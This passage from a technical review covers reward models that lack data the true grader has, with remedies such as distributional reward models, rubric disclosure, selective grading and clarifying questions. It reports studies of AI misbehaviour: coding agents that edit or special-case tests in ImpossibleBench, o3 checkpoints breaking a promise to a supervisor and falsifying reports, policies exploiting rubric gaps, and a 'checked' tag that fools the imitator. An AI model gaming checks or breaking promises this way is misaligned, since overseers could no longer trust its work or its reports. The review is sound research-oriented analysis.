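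Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, got more encouraging results from ordinary retraining. They ran four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human judges. In each round, they trained smaller reward models on its choices and then used those models to train a 410-million-parameter policy. The policy tended to exploit the reward less from round to round, and its true score rose, though most methods gained little after the third round. Some exploitation remained after the fourth round with every method. They mention that retraining could lead to a recurring cycle, and four rounds are too few to rule that out.

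Their best method combined the data from all rounds, which seems to conflict with the "checked" example, where old data preserved the misleading signal. The results probably differ because their simulated judge had no hidden data. Its choices depended only on the task and the outputs, so old comparisons were as valid as new ones, and more data made the reward model more accurate. When earlier authors had information that the policy lacks, the old verdicts are still correct, but what an output reveals about the hidden data depends on who wrote it.

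## Ways to change the average or its use

Refitting the imitator on the current policy's outputs corrects its averages for that policy, but the imitator still averages over the data hidden from it. Developers can also reveal some of that data to the imitator or the policy, or stop basing decisions on the average alone. Most of these changes fix one kind of failure and do little for the others.

### Giving the imitator some of the hidden data

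A policy that can read the user's profile learns to ignore it if the imitator can't read it too. If the developer gives the imitator the profile, the imitator predicts 1 for the right date and 0 for the wrong one, so training rewards the policy for using the profile.

A blind policy gains nothing from this, for the same reason it would still hedge under the true grader. But the extra data helps a developer choose among finished replies.

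The main difficulty is collecting the data for every output the imitator will score. A date service could ask users for their preferred order when they sign up. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that hidden data often goes unrecorded, for example when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

The imitator can sometimes infer information that nobody recorded. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, learn a collection of reward functions from unlabeled comparisons. They start with random candidates, shuffle the comparisons, and go through them one at a time, keeping only the candidates that rank each pair correctly, until one is left. If no remaining candidate ranks a pair correctly, they all stay in. Each new shuffle gives priority to different people's preferences, so after many rounds of selection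 and small random changes, the collection contains functions that suit different groups.

They tried this on the synthetic example in which a coin toss decides whether outputs of 0.8 or more are worth $2a$ or nothing. The method recovered a suitable function for heads and another for tails, while an older Bayesian method recovered only the one for heads. But to choose the right function for a group, the method needed new comparisons from that group, amounting to 2% of the training set, so a user who has given no feedback still gets an average.

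### Telling the policy what the grader wants

A policy that can read the note has no reason to hedge and passes every time. Even indirect clues can help. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on successive requests for the same project. Success rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 when the project's files included the tests from earlier requests. The tests for new behavior stayed hidden, but the visible ones revealed names and conventions that the next request depended on. The visible tests also helped the agents avoid breaking existing features, so learning those names and conventions doesn't account for all of the gain.

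However, a list of criteria also reveals what the grader won't check. Suppose 15 remarks would be useful to a reader, and the rubric contains ten of them chosen at random. A policy that can't see the rubric has a two-in-three chance of earning credit for each remark, so it makes all 15 unless the penalty for length is large. A policy that sees the rubric loses no credit by leaving out the other five, so with even a tiny length penalty it scores higher without them.

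Tests pose a similar problem. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but lowered performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored that performance. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by changing the tests, but agents could still write code that recognized the test cases and returned the expected answers.

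How much a model uses what it knows about its grader seems to depend on its training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behavior. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader wants honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. Giving the leadership the opposite preference matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shared it.

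Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The models came from two stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any of the documents, the late model broke its promise about as often as the copy that learned the grader rewards completion. Most of the gap therefore comes from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. In a second task, which gave the models an incentive to falsify reports, the late model's behavior also depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences than the early model's did.

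The same method gave similar but less consistent results for harmless choices of coding style. Over the o3 run, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferred style, though on some tasks the trend was weak or uncertain. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. That version favored the grader's style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, such training raised the figure only from 2 to 15.

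This is only indirect evidence about disclosing rubrics, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately made the grader's preferences conflict with the developer's. They also changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning rather than stating the grader's preferences in a prompt, where a model might suspect a test. The results suggest that heavily trained models may follow a grader's criteria even where these conflict with what people want. If so, disclosing the criteria works well when they are good but makes their gaps more dangerous when they are not.

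Disclosing the user's requirement is safer than disclosing the grading procedure. For the date request, "This user writes the day first" contains all the information the policy needs and none about which mistakes the grader would miss.

Developers who do disclose the criteria need to check whether the policy neglects everything else. In their work on Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues graded their policy's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the scores is a sign that the policy is exploiting the training judge, because a constant bias in either judge wouldn't make the gap grow. But both judges used the same rubric, so this check can't detect a decline in qualities that the rubric omits. Detecting that decline requires a judge to compare answers without the rubric, as in the medical experiments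 of Mahmoud and colleagues.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

When verdicts are graded, two outputs can have the same average even if one is mediocre for everybody and the other is excellent for most and terrible for a few. *Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, estimates a distribution of utilities for each output, so the developer can penalize bad outcomes.

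One version gives each output $a$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ in a comparison is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. A categorical version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced utilities instead. In both versions, the spread is meant to reflect hidden data, so it would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

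Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. For a reward model trained on all the pairs, the criterion behind each choice is hidden data. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often each model picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts.

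| Reward model | Training data | Score used | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
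| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 0.01 quantile is roughly the utility that an output falls below only 1% of the time. With this quantile, the categorical model preferred the harmful response 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the standard model trained on both kinds of data. The categorical model's helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. Switching the categorical model from the mean to the quantile reduced its rate of preferring the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing its accuracy.

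One prompt asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. A harmful answer rates well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness. In the normal-distribution model, the harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal but also a larger spread, so its low quantile was lower.

The method can also reveal that hidden data exists. The share of the variation in utility that the outputs themselves explain is

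$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

For the normal-distribution model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. The two models give considerably different values for the same data, so $r^2$ is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure.

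These experiments tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them. The estimated distributions also depend on assumptions that can't be checked using comparisons, since comparisons alone can't show which of two outputs has the higher mean. The formula for the normal version treats the two utilities as independent, although the same annotator judged both outputs by the same criterion.

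Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues object that separate distributions for each message don't record which users are harmed. Suppose messages A and B are each worth 1 to the same half of users and 0 to the rest, while message C is worth 1 to the other half and 0 to the first. All three messages have the same distribution. But sending A and B gives half of the users 2 and the others nothing, while sending A and C gives everyone 1. A collection of complete reward functions preserves this difference. On the same jailbreak test, their method scored the harmful response higher 17.6% of the time when it used the average of its reward functions and 15.0% when it used their tenth percentile. Its helpfulness accuracy was about 66% either way.

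Using a low quantile also has much the same drawback as judging outputs by their worst case. A policy trained on the 0.01 quantile would block neither shaft even if it were 95% sure where the miners were.

### Accept/reject verdicts

If the only verdicts are accept (1) and reject (0), an output's average verdict $m$ is its probability of acceptance, so it determines the whole distribution. The variance is $m(1 - m)$, and the $\alpha$-quantile is 1 if $m > 1 - \alpha$ and 0 otherwise. Training on the 0.01 quantile therefore rewards only outputs with a predicted acceptance rate above 0.99. All three date replies would score 0, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

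No such penalty can distinguish a hedge from a committed output with the same acceptance rate. If 70% of users put the month first, "March 4, 2026" passes 70% of the time, as often as the reply with both readings. The single date fails for every user who put the day first, and the hedged reply fails when the note forbids it, but the distribution of verdicts is the same.

Penalizing the variance can make the policy prefer a reply that is certain to fail over one that is accepted more than half the time. With the score $m - 3m(1 - m)$, "March 4, 2026" gets −0.19 at its original acceptance rate of 0.55, while a reply that is certain to fail gets 0.

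*Expectiles*, the best predictions under a squared loss that weights errors in one direction more heavily, at least avoid ties. If the loss weights overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates, the best predictions for "March 4, 2026", "April 3, 2026" and both readings are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.21. These rank the replies in the same order as the averages do, so the best reply doesn't change.

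*Conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance, averages the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% or the worst half. It would be a natural target for prediction when verdicts are graded, but Gneiting proves that no loss function makes it the unique best prediction for every distribution. Such loss functions do exist for quantiles and expectiles.

If one prediction minimizes the expected loss under two distributions, it also does so under any mixture of them, because the mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the other two. Suppose one output always scores 1, and another scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. The worst half of each output's scores averages 1. In an equal mixture, an eighth of the scores are 0 and half are 1, so the worst half averages 0.75. A loss minimized by the correct prediction of 1 for each output would therefore also be minimized by 1 for the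 mixture, where the correct answer is 0.75. Developers can still predict the whole distribution and calculate the average of the worst scores from it.

The imitator needs more than accept/reject verdicts to distinguish a hedge from a guess that succeeds equally often. The grader could record how much harm each failure would do, or the developer could record which user each verdict concerns.

### Using the true grader selectively

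The true grader is often too slow or expensive to judge every output, but it may be practical to use on a few. If the imitator is ideal, using the true grader's judgments to train a blind policy is mostly a waste, because they only add noise. They are more useful for checking outputs before release, training informed policies, and finding the imitator's mistakes.

Suppose a service is about to release 10,000 answers and can call the grader 1,000 times. It withholds any answer the grader rejects and loses nothing by doing so. The imitator's predictions are calibrated.

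| Kind of answer | Number | Predicted acceptance | Harm if a bad answer gets out | Expected harm prevented per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous | 1,500 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Medical | 500 | 0.97 | 100 | 3.00 |

Without any checks, the expected harm is 2,110 units. Checking answers at random prevents 211 units, and checking the answers with predictions closest to 0.5 prevents 300. The best plan is to check all the medical answers and use the other 500 calls on ambiguous ones, which prevents 1,650. The medical answers are the most important to check, even though the imitator is quite confident about them.

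This plan fails if the imitator is wrong about the medical answers. If the policy has learned to end them with "checked" and the imitator predicts a 0.999 chance of approval, the expected harm per answer appears to be only 0.1, so all 1,000 calls go to ambiguous answers. The service should reserve some calls for a random sample of each kind of answer. In a sample of 100 medical answers, the grader would reject about three, while the imitator would predict 0.1 rejections.

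Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested selective grading, in which a small reward model compares pairs of responses and only some pairs go to a slower judge, DeepSeek-R1. They treated the reward model as uncertain about a pair that was unlike its training data, and sent those pairs to the judge. On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and the judge alone 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge gave 91.6%, compared with 89.1% for the same number of random pairs. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but selecting by uncertainty was still more accurate for about the same running time, reaching 90.6% in 540 seconds compared with 89.1% in 541 seconds for random selection.

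They also used this combination to train a policy. With about 18% of comparisons going to the judge, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% with random selection and 28.1% with the reward model alone.

Xu and colleagues deliberately ignored the uncertainty that more training data wouldn't remove, because their judge couldn't resolve it either, but a grader with hidden data can. Even if an imitator correctly predicts that "March 4, 2026" passes 55% of the time, reading the note would still settle whether this particular reply passes. Which kind of uncertainty should trigger a call to the grader therefore depends on what data the grader has.

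### Asking the user or abstaining

A clarifying question can reveal hidden data to the policy and the imitator at the same time, because both can read the user's answer. If the policy asks which date order the user meant, it can then write the right date, which always passes. If the question costs the user $c$, asking earns $1 - c$, compared with 0.70 for giving both readings. It is better to ask when

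$$c < 0.30.$$

If only a share $a$ of users reply and the policy gives the others both readings, the limit falls to $0.30a$. A policy that can use the user's spelling already passes 87% of the time, so asking a question can raise its pass rate by at most 0.13.

The value of a question also depends on what it reveals. Asking whether a reply with both readings would be acceptable lets the policy pass 86.5% of the time, because it can give both readings to the 70% who say yes and guess March 4 for the rest. That question is worth 0.165, about half as much as asking for the date order. Yet the two questions reveal similar amounts of information, 0.88 and 0.99 bits, so a policy that chose questions only to reduce its uncertainty would rate them about equally.

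*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this kind of calculation. It lists possible intentions, simulates the user's answers, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also learned from corrections. If correcting a wrong date takes a user as much effort as answering a question, the policy should write "March 4, 2026" and wait, since only 45% of users will need to correct it. This assumes that the wrong date does no harm in the meantime.

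Models don't reliably ask good questions without such help. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), an untrained assistant asked questions in 51.9% of the conversations that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. Its accuracy was 0.782, compared with 0.792 when it never asked, and the penalty for asking reduced its reward from 0.584 to 0.486.

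The reward has to cover the whole conversation. A grader that judges only the first reply would reject a question because it contains no date. A fixed reward for asking can lead a policy to ask unnecessary questions. If that reward were 0.75, even a policy that could read the user's profile would ask, because the averaged reward for its best direct reply is only 0.70.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, add two terms to the reward for the final answer. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model gives to the correct answer. The other adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. On questions about financial tables, a model with only supervised training never asked for clarification. After training with these rewards, it asked on 87.3% of the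 ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones, and its answer score rose from 0.581 to 0.795. The method requires correct answers and ambiguity labels during training, so someone still has to supply hidden data. This study and the one by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both used language models to play the users, and real people may be less willing to answer.

When nobody can answer a question, the policy can abstain. If the grader gives credit $t$ for abstaining, a blind policy abstains whenever its best output has an acceptance rate below $t$. With ten equally likely readings and no credit for hedging, any $t$ above 0.1 stops the policy from guessing. But if $t$ were above 0.70 for the date request, the policy would give no date, even though 70% of users would have accepted an answer giving both readings.
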